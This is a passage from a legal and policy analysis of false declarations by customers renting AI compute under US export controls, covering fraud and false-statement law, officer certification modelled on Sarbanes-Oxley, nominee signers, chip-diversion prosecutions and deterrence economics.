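This answer concerns a particular fact on a particular date, so investigators can compare it with company registries, shareholder agreements and bank records. If the signer received monthly instructions from a parent company in Shanghai, investigators can also show that the signer knew the answer was false.

The wording still has gaps. A Shanghai group might own a Singapore holding company that owns another Singapore company. The signer for that second company could claim to have understood "parent" as the direct owner. "Ultimate parent", the term the export rules use, would prevent this defense. The form should probably also define "headquartered", in case a group has its registered office in one country and its managers in another.

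More seriously, a front company could give this answer truthfully. Suppose a Singaporean businessperson owns the tenant outright and rents the chips for a developer in Shenzhen under a secret contract. The tenant has no parent company. The November 2026 rule covers compute provided indirectly, but the sentence on the form covers only ownership. The provider would need a second statement, such as "we are not renting this capacity for any company headquartered in a D:5 country", before the tenant would have to tell a lie that could support a charge.

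#### "We will not serve military users"

A broken promise is a lie only if the person did not mean to keep it when they made it. If a tenant signs a declaration in January that it will not use the compute for military work, intending to keep it, and then accepts an army contract in June, it has not committed fraud. It may have breached its contract with the provider, which could close the account or sue.

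If the tenant had already agreed to work for the army in December, the promise misrepresented its intentions. Courts treat a present intention as a fact that a person can lie about. The Supreme Court applied this principle to mail fraud in *Durland v. United States* (1896).

Proving what a party intended when it made a promise can be difficult, even when it obviously broke the promise later. In 2016 a federal appeals court threw out a $1.27 billion penalty over loans that Countrywide, a mortgage lender, had sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The contracts promised loans of a certain quality, and the government had shown that many fell short. The court held that the government also had to prove that Countrywide already meant to break the promise when it made the contracts.

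Appeals courts have also disagreed on whether a promise can be a false statement under section 1001. In *United States v. Shah* (1995), the Fifth Circuit held that a government contract bidder's promise not to disclose prices to competitors could be one. In *United States v. Blankenship* (2004), the Eleventh Circuit reversed convictions based on contracts that the parties allegedly never meant to carry out, because it did not consider a valid contract to be a false factual claim.

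The EAR partly close this gap for statements that reach BIS. Section 764.2(g)(2) treats every statement as "continuing in effect" and requires whoever made it to notify BIS in writing of any material change of fact or intention. They must do so as soon as they have information that would alert a reasonably prudent person to the change. If the tenant's January promise reached BIS with a license application, failing to report the army contract in June could be a violation, even though the promise was sincere.

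A provider that wants more than a promise about future use can ask the customer to declare a present fact, such as "We have no contract, offer or negotiations to supply this model or compute to a military user." A signed contract or an email would disprove that. The provider can still require the promise too, since breaking it would be a reason to close the account.

### Whether the lie mattered

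A false answer also has to be material, and this was a serious problem for many rentals before November 19, 2026. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that exporting advanced chips to a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau requires a license, wherever the company is located. BIS introduced this requirement in November 2023. A Singapore subsidiary that bought 1,000 H100s and hid its Shanghai parent was therefore lying about a fact that determined whether the export needed a license.

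The legal position was different if the same subsidiary rented the chips. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes BIS's earlier view that no "export" occurred when foreigners used software on an American server without downloading it or receiving controlled technology. Together with BIS's 2009 and 2014 positions on cloud computing, this view would let a tenant argue that its parent company was irrelevant to any decision BIS could make about the rental.

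The argument is good but not conclusive. A lie that hides nothing illegal can still be material if it could have affected an agency's decision to investigate, inspect a site or add a company to the Entity List. This helps prosecutors if BIS had asked about the tenant. But if BIS had never heard of the rental and nobody was going to tell it, prosecutors would struggle to identify a decision that the lie could have influenced.

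In a wire fraud case, materiality concerns the provider's decision. Even a tenant with a lawful order might hide a Chinese parent because the provider refuses such customers, charges them more or fears losing its supply of chips. The lie is then clearly material, whatever the export rules required. If the provider knowingly rented to other Chinese companies on the same terms, the defense could argue that the lie made no difference to the provider's decision. *Kousisis* did not settle exactly how important a lie has to be, so the provider's written policies and its treatment of other customers would be valuable evidence.

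BIS may also dispute that the earlier access was lawful. Even if a court accepted BIS's interpretation, prosecutors in a criminal case would still have to prove willfulness. A tenant that had relied on BIS's old advisory opinions would have a strong defense to a charge of unlawful access, though not necessarily to a charge of lying.

### Smuggling without goods

Smuggling charges appear in several of the chip cases, but they would not fit an ordinary rental. The smuggling statute, Section 554, covers exporting "merchandise, article, or object" from the United States contrary to law, and buying, selling or concealing such goods before an illegal export. A developer in Shenzhen who logs in to chips in Malaysia moves no goods out of the United States. Even if the chips were in Virginia, computing time would not obviously count as merchandise.

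Prosecutors might try to treat the finished weights as an "object" when the tenant downloads them from an American data center, but they would still have to identify a law that the download broke. That has become harder for the weights themselves because, according to Morrison Foerster, the November rule removed the export classification that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for AI model weights.

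A tenant's lie can contribute to smuggling if it comes before the chips are shipped. Suppose a provider in Thailand needs a customer before it can order 2,000 chips from California. A front company posing as that customer signs a false declaration, the provider passes it to the exporter, and the chips leave the United States without a necessary license. If the people behind the front company knew this, they would come much closer to helping with an illegal export than if they had told the same lie about chips already in the Thai data center.

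### What changes for a tenant in November 2026

The November rule makes lies about headquarters much more clearly material, because the location of the headquarters can determine whether the chips may serve a tenant without a license. The same is now true of false claims to the exemption for recommender systems.

The Bureau of Industry and Security places the duty to obtain a license on the data center or another "party making the transfer". A tenant that only logs in would argue that it has not transferred anything.

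Prosecutors could charge the tenant with causing the provider's violation, but the license requirement depends on what the provider knew. If the tenant lied so well that the provider had no idea who it was, the provider may not have violated the rule, so the tenant may not have caused a violation. This charge would be easier if the lie was clumsy and left the provider suspicious.

Three other provisions may avoid the problem:

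- The misrepresentation clause punishes the statement itself, although the statement probably has to reach an agency.
- The evasion clause, section 764.2(h), prohibits any action taken with intent to evade the EAR. It does not require a false statement to the government or a violation by the provider.
- Under 18 U.S.C. 2, prosecutors could combine the provider's innocent act with the tenant's guilty knowledge.

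The evasion clause seems the best fit for a tenant who lies only to the provider. If the tenant's managers knew that the provider needed a license to serve them, and used a front company to hide this, they intended to avoid the requirement. The export statute's maximum sentence of 20 years would then apply. But the rule is only a few weeks old, and nobody has yet tested this theory on a tenant. A defendant could argue that the license requirement never arose, so there was nothing to evade.

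The grace period for existing services, which ends in mid-February 2027, may produce some of the first clear cases, because many providers will presumably ask their tenants again about ownership and use. If a provider includes a tenant's false answer in its application, the tenant has indirectly made a false statement to BIS. The prosecutor then does not need to read section 764.2(g) broadly enough to cover a form that the provider never submitted.

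### State laws on AI developers

California and New York also have laws against false statements by AI developers, but those laws were not written for compute rentals. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of the largest models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models or how they manage those risks. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own published safety framework. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from developers of that size. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

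New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 barred large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about the safety documents it required. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law. Penalties under the RAISE Act are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

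Neither law would normally apply to a tenant that lies about its parent company, because a claim about ownership is not a statement about catastrophic risk. A tenant that falsely told its provider it had tested a model for dangerous abilities would come closer to being covered. It would also have to be training on a very large scale, because both laws are aimed at models that take more than 10^26 operations to train, about ten times what 10,000 H200s deliver in a month.

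## Certification by a company officer

Most charges over a false declaration depend on what some person knew, and in a large company that knowledge can be scattered. Suppose a tenant declares that it is training a shopping assistant for its own use. An engineer knows what data the model learns from, a finance manager knows who paid the deposit, and a sales director has promised the model's weights to a client. Together these facts may show that the declaration is false, even though nobody at the company has lied.

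If a senior executive has to sign the declaration, investigators know whom to question first, and the executive has a personal reason to ask around before signing. Edgevana's questionnaire and BIS's recommended form of May 2025 both call for a signature, but one from a mid-level manager with signing authority would probably satisfy either.

### From the engineer to the officer

The 26-day run described earlier trains a 100-billion-parameter customer-service model on 15 trillion tokens. The chief executive would not know the token count firsthand and would have to ask the research lead, who would ask the engineer who set up the job. The research lead and the engineer could each sign a short statement about their own part of the work. Compliance lawyers call this statement a sub-certification.

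The engineer can vouch for the model's size, the datasets, and the servers that receive copies of the weights, because all of this is in the job's configuration files. But the engineer may not know whether another team will continue the training elsewhere. The research lead should know, and can certify that this run is the whole project and that no other provider is involved.

The engineer and the legal department may not know who is paying or who has been promised the model, so the officer also needs statements from finance and from whoever handles contracts. The officer can then compare the answers. If the engineer reports that copies of the weights go every night to a server the company does not own, and the legal department reports no outside client, the officer needs to find out why before signing.

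More signers also mean more people who must either go along with a lie or refuse to sign. But the officer may use the sub-certifications to blame the subordinates who signed them. Both happened at HealthSouth, an American chain of rehabilitation hospitals, under the best-known officer certification law.

### Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Two of its sections require the chief executive and chief financial officer of a publicly traded company to certify its periodic reports.

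The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces Section 302, the civil provision. As *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* explains, the officers vouch for the accuracy of the report and for the internal controls that produce its figures. They certify accuracy only "based on my knowledge", but they must also certify that they have designed controls to bring them important information. An officer who heard nothing about a fraud may have to explain why those controls failed.

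Section 906 is the criminal provision, codified in Title 18 of the U.S. Code. It requires the two officers to certify that the report complies with securities law and "fairly presents, in all material respects" the company's finances. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet these requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the officer does so willfully, the maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million.

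The section sets no separate penalty for refusing to sign. According to a letter that Biden (2003) put in the Senate record in *Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, H.R. 3763*, the Justice Department believed it could use other laws to prosecute executives who refused. A compute customer that refuses to sign a provider's form would normally just lose the booking.

#### The Scrushy acquittal

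Richard Scrushy, HealthSouth's founder, was the first chief executive to face charges under the Act. Prosecutors put the accounting fraud at $2.7 billion. According to PBS's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges*, 15 former executives pleaded guilty, and five of them, all former finance chiefs, testified against him. Two had admitted false certification among other crimes. The defense blamed the finance chiefs and argued that they had hidden the fraud from Scrushy. In June 2005 the jury acquitted him on every count.

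Nobody doubted that Scrushy had signed, but his signature could not prove what he knew. One lawyer explained in The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* that if the jurors had decided Scrushy knew of the fraud, finding that he had certified falsely would have been the next logical step. The certification charge therefore added little to the fraud charges. It was not central to the case, and a legal analyst told the Los Angeles Times (2005) that it was "one out of 36 counts".

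The Act may have had more effect lower down in the company. Fox News' *HealthSouth Founder Scrushy Acquitted on All Counts* reports that lower-level workers balked at continuing the fraud in mid-2002, as the scheme began to unravel under pressure from the new law. This is only modest evidence, because it appears in an account of the defense's case, but a chain of signatures should have this effect.

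#### How often anyone enforces it

Criminal charges under section 906 seem to be rare, though no recent count appears to exist. *Threat of Jail Time Has Not Yet Been Used to Give Sarbanes-Oxley* (2012), a law firm's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, said that the government was not using the criminal penalty. It explains that after a jury acquitted two Bear Stearns fund managers in 2009, the government began to doubt that it could persuade juries in complex financial cases. A case about whether a training run matched its declaration could be at least as technical.

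Civil enforcement is better documented. In *Unflexed Muscle* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), Marc Steinberg and A.B. Steinberg count fewer than two dozen SEC actions over officer certifications from 2020 to 2024. The SEC filed 784 enforcement actions in total in fiscal year 2023. Most of the certification cases involved small companies, and nearly all added the certification claim to a fraud case. The SEC can also act against careless officers, but it has never brought a case solely over a negligent certification, and it has apparently brought only one case solely over a knowingly false certification.

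The SEC has nonetheless used the rule against a chief executive who allegedly signed both a filing and its certification without reading either. Posner describes the complaint in *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications*.

### New York's cybersecurity certificates

New York's financial regulator requires banks, insurers and other firms it supervises to report every April on whether they complied with its cybersecurity rules in the previous year. The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer both sign the report, according to JD Supra's *Are You Ready for It?*. Big I New York, an association of insurance agents, writes in a summary that a certification of compliance must rest on "data and documentation sufficient to accurately determine and demonstrate material compliance". Firms must keep the supporting documents for five years.

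Under the old rule, a firm could not certify if it had found any noncompliance, however minor or quickly fixed. It can now file an acknowledgment of noncompliance, which identifies the sections it did not materially meet and either describes the remaining repairs or confirms that they are complete. A similar option would suit AI training well, because an honest research lead often does not know a model's final size when the booking starts, and an officer who cannot record that uncertainty has to guess or refuse to sign.

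The certificates alone do not seem to reveal much. In August 2025 the regulator fined Healthplex, an insurance agent and claims adjuster, $2 million, partly for improper certifications covering at least 2018 through 2021. Steptoe's *Three Key Takeaways from the NY DFS Healthplex Settlement* explains that a phishing attack and the firm's response to it triggered the investigation, and by then the firm had filed several improper certificates. Cooley's *Upcoming compliance certification* warns that whoever signs a false certificate could be personally liable, but here the company paid the fine.

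### Certifications in Justice Department settlements

In March 2022, Assistant Attorney General Kenneth Polite announced that the Justice Department would consider requiring chief executives and chief compliance officers to certify their company's compliance program as part of some corporate settlements. Polite said the requirement was meant to ensure that compliance officers received the relevant information and could raise concerns before signing, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2022). The commodities trader Glencore accepted such a requirement that year, according to Crowell's *Empowering Chief Compliance Officers?*. Sidley's *White Collar* (2022) noted that signers could face individual criminal liability for a false statement.

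The department still uses these certifications, but the signer is not always a compliance officer. In July 2026, the agricultural company Scoular agreed to pay more than $10 million over bribes to Mexican officials (Justice Department's *Agricultural Company to Pay Over $10M to Resolve Foreign Bribery Case*). At the end of the three-year agreement, its chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that the company has made the disclosures it promised. The chief executive and chief legal officer must certify the compliance program. Compliance Podcast Network's *The Scoular DPA Part 4* reports a critic's complaint that if the chief legal officer also runs compliance, the company lacks the independent compliance function that prosecutors say they want.

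The requirement is not automatic either. According to Debevoise (2026), a department-wide policy from March 2026 gives prosecutors discretion over compliance obligations for companies that do not qualify for its two more lenient paths.

The most relevant model for compute is the Justice Department's *Plea Agreement* with Cadence, because it concerns export controls. When Cadence's probation ends, three years after sentencing unless the department changes the date, an authorized officer must sign two certificates. In one, the officer certifies that the company has disclosed "any and all evidence or allegations" of export crimes that the agreement covers. The other is weaker. Based on the officer's "review and understanding", it certifies that the compliance program is "reasonably designed to detect and prevent violations", so a later violation would not by itself make it false.

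Both certificates contain a clause that treats them as material statements to the US government, made in the Northern District of California. This heads off arguments about whether the statements mattered and where prosecutors may bring a case.

### Did certification make company reports more accurate?

The research on Sarbanes-Oxley does not settle this. Several studies use an SEC order of June 27, 2002, a month before the Act, that told the chief executives and chief financial officers of large companies to swear that their companies' figures were accurate. If investors found the signatures informative, share prices should have moved when companies certified or missed the deadline.

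Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem studied 688 companies that had to certify by August 14. In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, they found no meaningful price reaction for companies that certified or for those that had not done so by the next day. Haslem said in a Florida State University release (2007) that this was because the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad".

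*CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) reached the opposite conclusion about the same order, reporting that certifying companies' shares did better than expected on average. Shares in 42 bank holding companies also beat expectations by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points on the day of certification, mostly because of banks that signed before the deadline. Investors may have learned something from a bank's willingness to sign early that they could not have learned if every bank had signed on the same day. A researcher at UC Davis told the SEC in 2003 that share prices became more volatile shortly after certification, although reassurance might be expected to make them less volatile.

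These studies measure what investors believed, and a company's accounts can become more accurate without its share price changing. A 2008 study by Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys came closer to measuring reporting quality. It found that after the Act, American companies relied less on accounting estimates to improve their reported profits and more on real business decisions, such as cutting discretionary spending. If compute customers behaved similarly, officer certification might make their forms more accurate but also lead them to arrange more projects so that awkward questions did not apply.

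Even that result can't be credited to the signatures. The same Act strengthened audit committees, restricted what else auditors could sell their clients, and banned most company loans to executives. WorldCom went bankrupt that July, and Enron's auditor was collapsing. Since the certification rules soon covered nearly all listed companies, researchers had no good comparison group. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, Romano (2005) reviewed the Act's main governance requirements, including certification, and argued for making them optional.

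If BIS introduced officer certification for compute, it could begin with the largest rentals and extend the requirement to smaller ones in stages. Researchers could then compare declarations just above and just below the cutoff, a comparison that Congress made nearly impossible for Sarbanes-Oxley.

### A draft statement for a training run

An officer of an honest company could sign most of the following sentences. The last three should make a careful officer hesitate.

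| Sentence | Rests on | Where the officer would get the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "I am the chief executive and have the authority to stop this run." | Personal knowledge | The officer's own job |
| "I am not acting as a nominee for anyone." | Personal knowledge | The officer's own arrangements |
| "I have read the attached statements from research, finance and legal." | Personal knowledge | Reading them |
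| "Our ultimate parent is [name], headquartered in [place]." | Reasonable inquiry | Share registers and the finance chief |
| "The run will train one model with about 100 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens." | Reasonable inquiry | The engineer and research lead |
| "We are using no other provider to train this model." | Reasonable inquiry | The research lead, checked against invoices |
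| "Nobody outside the company has funded this run or has a right to the weights." | Reasonable inquiry | Bank records and contracts |
| "We have no contract, offer or negotiations to supply the model to a military user." | Reasonable inquiry | Legal and sales staff |
| "Only our customer-service department will ever use the model." | Hope | Nobody can know |
| "No military user will ever gain access to it." | Hope | Nobody can know |
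| "The model will be unable to help anyone write malware." | Hope | Testing after training, and then only in part |

The last three sentences are predictions, and it is as hard to prosecute an officer for a wrong prediction as for a broken promise. If a form contains many such sentences, honest officers may also get used to signing things they don't believe.

The Cadence certificate suggests a way to rewrite them. Instead of giving a guarantee about military users, the officer could certify that the company screens everyone it supplies the model to, and attach the screening procedure. Research and legal staff can confirm that the procedure exists and that someone follows it. The sentence about malware could become "We will test the finished model for this ability before releasing it and send the provider the results". This is still a promise, but the provider will find out fairly soon whether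 the company has kept it.

#### "To the best of my knowledge"

Lawyers will want to put "to the best of my knowledge" in front of every sentence, and BIS-711 and the banks' ownership form already use similar wording. The phrase is fair for sentences based on the officer's inquiries, since an officer should not go to prison because an engineer misread a file.

But the phrase "to the best of my knowledge" also turns a claim about the company into a claim about what the officer knows. An officer who has carefully avoided finding out can truthfully certify that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody outside the company has funded the run. The officer in the SEC complaint who read neither document might have been able to make a similar statement truthfully.

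The provider can accept the phrase and add another sentence: "Before signing, I put each of these questions to the people listed below and have kept their written answers." The officer knows whether that is true, and investigators can check it by asking for the answers, especially if the company has to keep them for five years, as in New York. An officer who signs without asking anyone has made a false statement about the inquiry, even if prosecutors can't prove that the officer knew about the concealed client.

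### Nominee signers

An officer's certification gives much less protection when the company exists only to hide who is behind it. Singapore, for example, requires every company to have at least one director who lives there, and some people serve as nominee directors for a fee. A foreign entrepreneur can lawfully use a nominee, and so can a developer in Shenzhen that wants a Singapore company to rent 2,000 H100s.

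The nominee may sign in good faith after hearing that the client is a shopping startup. Two more paid signers could supply the statements from "research" and "finance". The provider would then receive a complete set of certifications from people who know nothing about the job, and the developer's name would not appear anywhere.

Someone can forge an officer's signature instead of having a nominee sign. In one US indictment, prosecutors alleged that a company filed Sarbanes-Oxley certifications in the name of a finance chief who had not signed them.

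The most useful questions to ask a nominee director are about the nominee's own position. A hired director may know nothing about the model but does know who pays their fee, how many other companies they serve, and whether anyone else can give them orders. This is why the draft includes its second sentence. A nominee who signs it is probably lying about their own position. If the nominee refuses, the provider learns what it needed to ask.

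### Signers beyond the reach of US courts

Steven Chang, one of the three defendants in the Super Micro case, was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. An officer in Shenzhen who signs a false declaration runs even less risk. China and the United States have no extradition treaty, so the threat of 20 years in prison matters little to an officer who never needs to travel to a country that might extradite them.

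One remedy would be to require an officer of the ultimate parent to sign. That officer is more likely than a subsidiary's director to know about clients elsewhere in the group. The January 2026 rule already requires exporters to trace some ownership up to the ultimate parent for their list of remote users.

If an officer of a parent company in Shanghai signs, the provider learns where the headquarters is and can apply for a license. US courts can't reach the officer, but that hardly matters for the license requirement. The remedy does nothing about a front company with no parent.

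A provider could instead require a signer who lives in the United States, where prosecutors could arrest them. But the diversion cases give little reason to expect that this would prevent false certifications. Tommy Shad English, who allegedly signed false certifications for two Thai buyers, is American. The rule would also force an honest foreign startup with no American staff to hire a signer, and some Americans would probably start selling their services as nominees.

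Copying Cadence's clause about the Northern District of California would not solve the problem either. Cadence's officer sends the certificate to the Justice Department, so it is plainly meant for the government. A provider in Malaysia could print the same words on its own form, but they would have little effect unless BIS received the form or at least required it. Even then, someone would have to bring the signer to court.

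A government can put pressure on foreign signers without arresting them, by controlling their companies' access to its market. German companies listed in the United States had to certify their accounts under Sarbanes-Oxley, and they complained loudly. *Shock Therapy for Aktiengesellschaften* (2005) argued that those that stayed listed would gain more than the requirement cost them. BIS could make an officer's certificate a condition of a license, and restrict a company's future access to American chips if the certificate proved false. A cloud company with years of orders ahead would take that seriously, but a front company set up for one 60-day booking might not.

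### Small customers

A five-person startup can easily complete the chain of sign-offs, because the chief executive may also be the engineer. Similarly, most members of New York's insurance agents' association have no chief information security officer, and if one person does both jobs, that person signs in both places, according to Big I New York's *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed*. The second signature then adds no independent check. At a university laboratory, by contrast, the officer with authority to sign may be a vice president who has never met the researchers.

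The main cost is legal advice. If a lawyer charges $5,000 to review the statement, the review adds about 0.5% to the bill for renting 760 H100s for 30 days at $2 per chip-hour. For eight chips rented for a week, the review would cost nearly twice as much as the rental. Officer certification therefore makes sense only for rentals above a certain size, and the November rule's 12 million TPP is an obvious threshold. New York also reduces the duty for small firms, and 92% of the association's members qualify for a limited exemption under which they report only on the rules that apply to them.

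Above the threshold, a provider could add a half-hour call with the signer, which would be a very small burden for an honest customer. A real chief executive should be able to explain why the company wants the model and who is building it. A nominee could rehearse the answers, but the concealed developer would first have to tell the nominee something about the project, and investigators could later ask the nominee where those answers came from.

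## How a false declaration supports prosecution and deterrence

Suppose a nominee director signs a declaration that a Singapore company is not renting 2,000 H100s for anyone headquartered in a D:5 country. The 60-day booking ends, a developer in Shenzhen downloads the finished model, and the Singapore company closes. A year later, a former employee tells US investigators who the client was. Investigators can now use the declaration as evidence, even though it did not prevent the training.

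### What the signed form gives a prosecutor

If the provider had never asked about clients, the director could say there had been nothing to disclose. The form removes that excuse by recording a specific, dated claim, which investigators can compare with the company's contracts and bank records from the same week. The date also matters because federal prosecutors generally have to bring charges within five years of an offense, or of the last act in a conspiracy.

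The form also names a person. A director might claim that someone else clicked the button, but investigators can test that claim against a log like Exoscale's, which records an email address and a time.

A conviction under the export statute requires proof of willfulness, which generally means that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. A hired director who had never heard of chip controls might have a defense. That defense is weaker if the form explained, just above the signature, that US rules may require a license to serve companies headquartered in D:5 countries. A provider can easily add that sentence. It would show that the director knew about the restriction, but not that the director knew about the client in Shenzhen.

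Prosecutors may not have to prove that a delivery took place, because the export statute covers attempts and conspiracies as well as completed violations, as Fox sets out in the complaint against Benlin Yuan. The general federal conspiracy statute requires at least one act toward carrying out the plan, and sending a false certification can be that act. For a rental, prosecutors would still have to show that the plan would have broken the law if completed.

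Investigators can also use the form before they charge anyone. A conflict between the form and a bank transfer may help them get a warrant for the signer's email. They can also show the signer the form and ask whether it is true. A signer who repeats the lie has lied to a federal agent, which is much easier to charge than a false answer in a provider's files. Freifeld reports a similar allegation from the indictment in the Super Micro case, that Ting-Wei Sun made false statements to a Commerce Department officer who had come to inspect the servers.

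### The evidence in two cases

The Thailand and Super Micro cases show how much prosecutors rely on documents. Prosecutors do not publicly say what each piece of evidence is meant to prove, so the matching in this table is an interpretation.

| What prosecutors need to show | Thailand | Super Micro |
|---|---|---|
| Someone made a false claim | Two signed certifications | Records naming the Southeast Asian buyer as the end user, and false leases |
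| The defendants knew about the restriction | The wording of the earlier certification, and an email from the seller | Alleged efforts to get around the seller's compliance team |
| They knew the real destination | Text messages about China | Encrypted messages about where in China to send servers |
| They acted on the plan | Two orders and a payment of more than $20 million | Orders, repackaging and replica servers |

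In the Thailand case, the seller told Tommy Shad English in a January 2024 email that China was "an embargoed country restricted by the US government", according to the U.S. Department of Justice. English allegedly signed the other certification three months later, for a different Thai company. The email is especially useful to prosecutors because it would make it hard for him to claim he didn't know the rule.

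But English could still say he believed the Thai companies were the real buyers. Prosecutors rely on the text messages to rebut that. These include a July 2023 discussion of what the chips would sell for in China, and Stanley Yi Zheng's instruction to leave China out of a message to possible partners. The certifications alone would have given prosecutors only two failed orders and a buyer in Thailand that the chip maker couldn't verify. Prosecutors would still have had a good conspiracy case without the certifications, but these make it harder for the defendants to say that they only talked.

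None of these cases rests on a false declaration alone. In the Super Micro case, camera footage shows Sun and another broker with the replica servers, but it can't show what Yih-Shyan Liaw knew, so the messages matter more in the case against Liaw. In Operation Gatekeeper, investigators had a cooperating employee and an undercover agent.

#### How questions produced evidence

Some of the most damaging messages exist because a seller asked the customer for information. Matthew Kelly passed on a supplier's request for company details, and English replied with a text about faking them.

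Super Micro's compliance team had a similar effect. When it questioned the buyer's purchases, the defendants allegedly used encrypted apps to exchange draft answers containing false information, according to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) adds that the team held shipments and began audits. Ruei-Tsang Chang then allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if the buyer had enough data center space for its servers.

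Each of those lies involved more people. Investigators can ask a landlord whether a lease is real, and they can ask an auditor who selected them. A customer can give a one-line answer such as "AI research" without involving anyone else. A compute provider could make lying harder by also asking for the client contract behind a booking, or for the name of the engineer who will run the work.

### Uses short of a trial

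A provider whose contract allows it can close an account over a false declaration without proving a crime. Providers often hesitate to do so for commercial reasons. According to CRN's account of the indictment, the Southeast Asian buyer brought in about $99.7 million in Super Micro's fourth fiscal quarter of 2024, making it the company's eleventh most profitable customer. Super Micro ended its relationship with Sun on the day prosecutors announced the charges, and put Liaw and Chang on leave.

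The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can seek civil penalties instead of, or alongside, a criminal case. It reports that in fiscal year 2025 it completed 53 civil enforcement actions and imposed about $108 million in penalties. Cadence's $95.3 million penalty appears to account for most of that. If so, the other 52 averaged about $245,000. BIS also sent 455 warning letters, which carry no penalty but make a recipient's later claim of ignorance less believable.

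Forfeiture takes away the goods or the proceeds. In the Florida case, the government wants to keep 50 H200 chips (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). A rental leaves less to forfeit, because the chips belong to the provider, who may be innocent. Prosecutors could pursue the broker's fee, but a court order to surrender the model would not reach copies in Shenzhen.

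BIS can also put a company on the Entity List on the basis of risk, as it did with Megaspeed on November 23, 2026. Fifteen days later, prosecutors unsealed a new version of the Super Micro indictment, which now alleges that the defendants diverted servers to China on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, among others, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants. No court has tested the allegations, but they strengthen the suspicion that some of the servers bought for Megaspeed went to China.

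Finally, prosecutors can press a minor signer to cooperate, because signing a false declaration can expose that person to prosecution. The nominee director in Singapore may have earned a small fee and have little loyalty to the developer. In US courts, a defendant who gives substantial help in another person's case can receive a shorter sentence. The public record has no clear example of this in the chip cases. According to Fox, the employee who helped investigators in Operation Gatekeeper was not promised leniency, and Freifeld's report of Sun's guilty plea does not mention cooperation.

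### When lying pays

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people weigh crimes much as they weigh other risky choices. Suppose a lie brings a gain G if it succeeds, and a loss F if it fails, with a chance p of failing:

expected value of lying = (1 − p) × G − p × F

This is positive, so lying pays, unless p is greater than:

G ÷ (G + F)

If a broker would gain $5 million from an undetected false declaration and lose $20 million if caught, lying breaks even when the chance of being caught is 5 ÷ 25, or 20%. The broker gains $2.5 million on average if that chance is 10%, and loses the same amount on average if it is 30%. A $5 million gain is plausible for hardware, because Kelly's draft message to possible partners described "millions of dollars in profits per order".

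In the formula, a liar who is caught also loses the gain. If the broker kept the $5 million and paid only the $20 million fine, the break-even chance would rise to 25%. Forfeiture therefore strengthens deterrence even when the fine stays the same.

A liar counts as "caught" only if they suffer the loss. Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone notices the lie, a 50% chance that investigators then pursue it, and a 60% chance that they then succeed in imposing a penalty. The chance of all three happening is only 9%, less than half the chance required in the example.

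Actual sentences are often lighter than the maximum penalties. One defendant in BIS's list of convictions for 2025 filed false export information for a stolen-vehicle smuggling operation and received six months of home confinement, two years of probation and a $4,000 fine. In another case, a company and its owner admitted to conspiring to order chipmaking chemicals for a Chinese technology company and submitting false documents to the government. The court fined the company $120,000 and its owner $5,500 and put both on probation for a year, according to *Company owner fined for export violation*.

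#### Signers abroad and empty shells

The break-even chance depends heavily on who is lying. All the losses below are illustrative, and the gain is $5 million in each row.

| Who lies | Loss if caught | Lying pays unless the chance of being caught exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company that needs American chips for years | $100 million | 4.8% |
| The broker in the example | $20 million | 20% |
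| A small company with $500,000 in the bank | $500,000 | 91% |
| An empty shell controlled from abroad | Nothing | 100% |

No realistic amount of checking deters the company in the last row, because it has nothing to lose. Raising the maximum fine doesn't help either, and owners who stay in China have little to fear from arrest.

The person who signs for the shell has different incentives. Suppose a nominee director in Singapore earns $20,000 for signing and would regard prosecution as a $500,000 loss. Signing is then worthwhile only if the chance of prosecution is below about 4%, so even modest enforcement could deter the director. But the developer can pay more. If the director expects a 10% chance of prosecution, a fee of about $56,000 makes up for the risk, which is a small part of the developer's $5 million gain.

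A provider can strengthen deterrence by taking a deposit that the customer loses if its declaration is false. With a $2 million deposit, the break-even chance falls from 100% to 71% even for the empty shell. The provider could keep the money without finding the owners, although courts in many countries refuse to enforce a contract penalty far above the actual loss. An honest startup would also have to put up the $2 million.

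### Certainty and severity

In the formula, the chance of being caught and the size of the loss matter about equally. With a 5% chance of being caught and a $20 million loss, the lie is worth $3.75 million. Doubling only the loss reduces that to $2.75 million, and doubling only the chance of being caught reduces it to $2.5 million.

Certainty has a larger advantage over severity in research on actual offenders. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence in 2013 and concluded that the chance of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Lengthening already long sentences seems to deter especially little. Much of this research concerns street crime, where people may act on impulse. A broker who spends months arranging a $170 million order has time to consider the maximum sentence, so severity may matter more in such cases.

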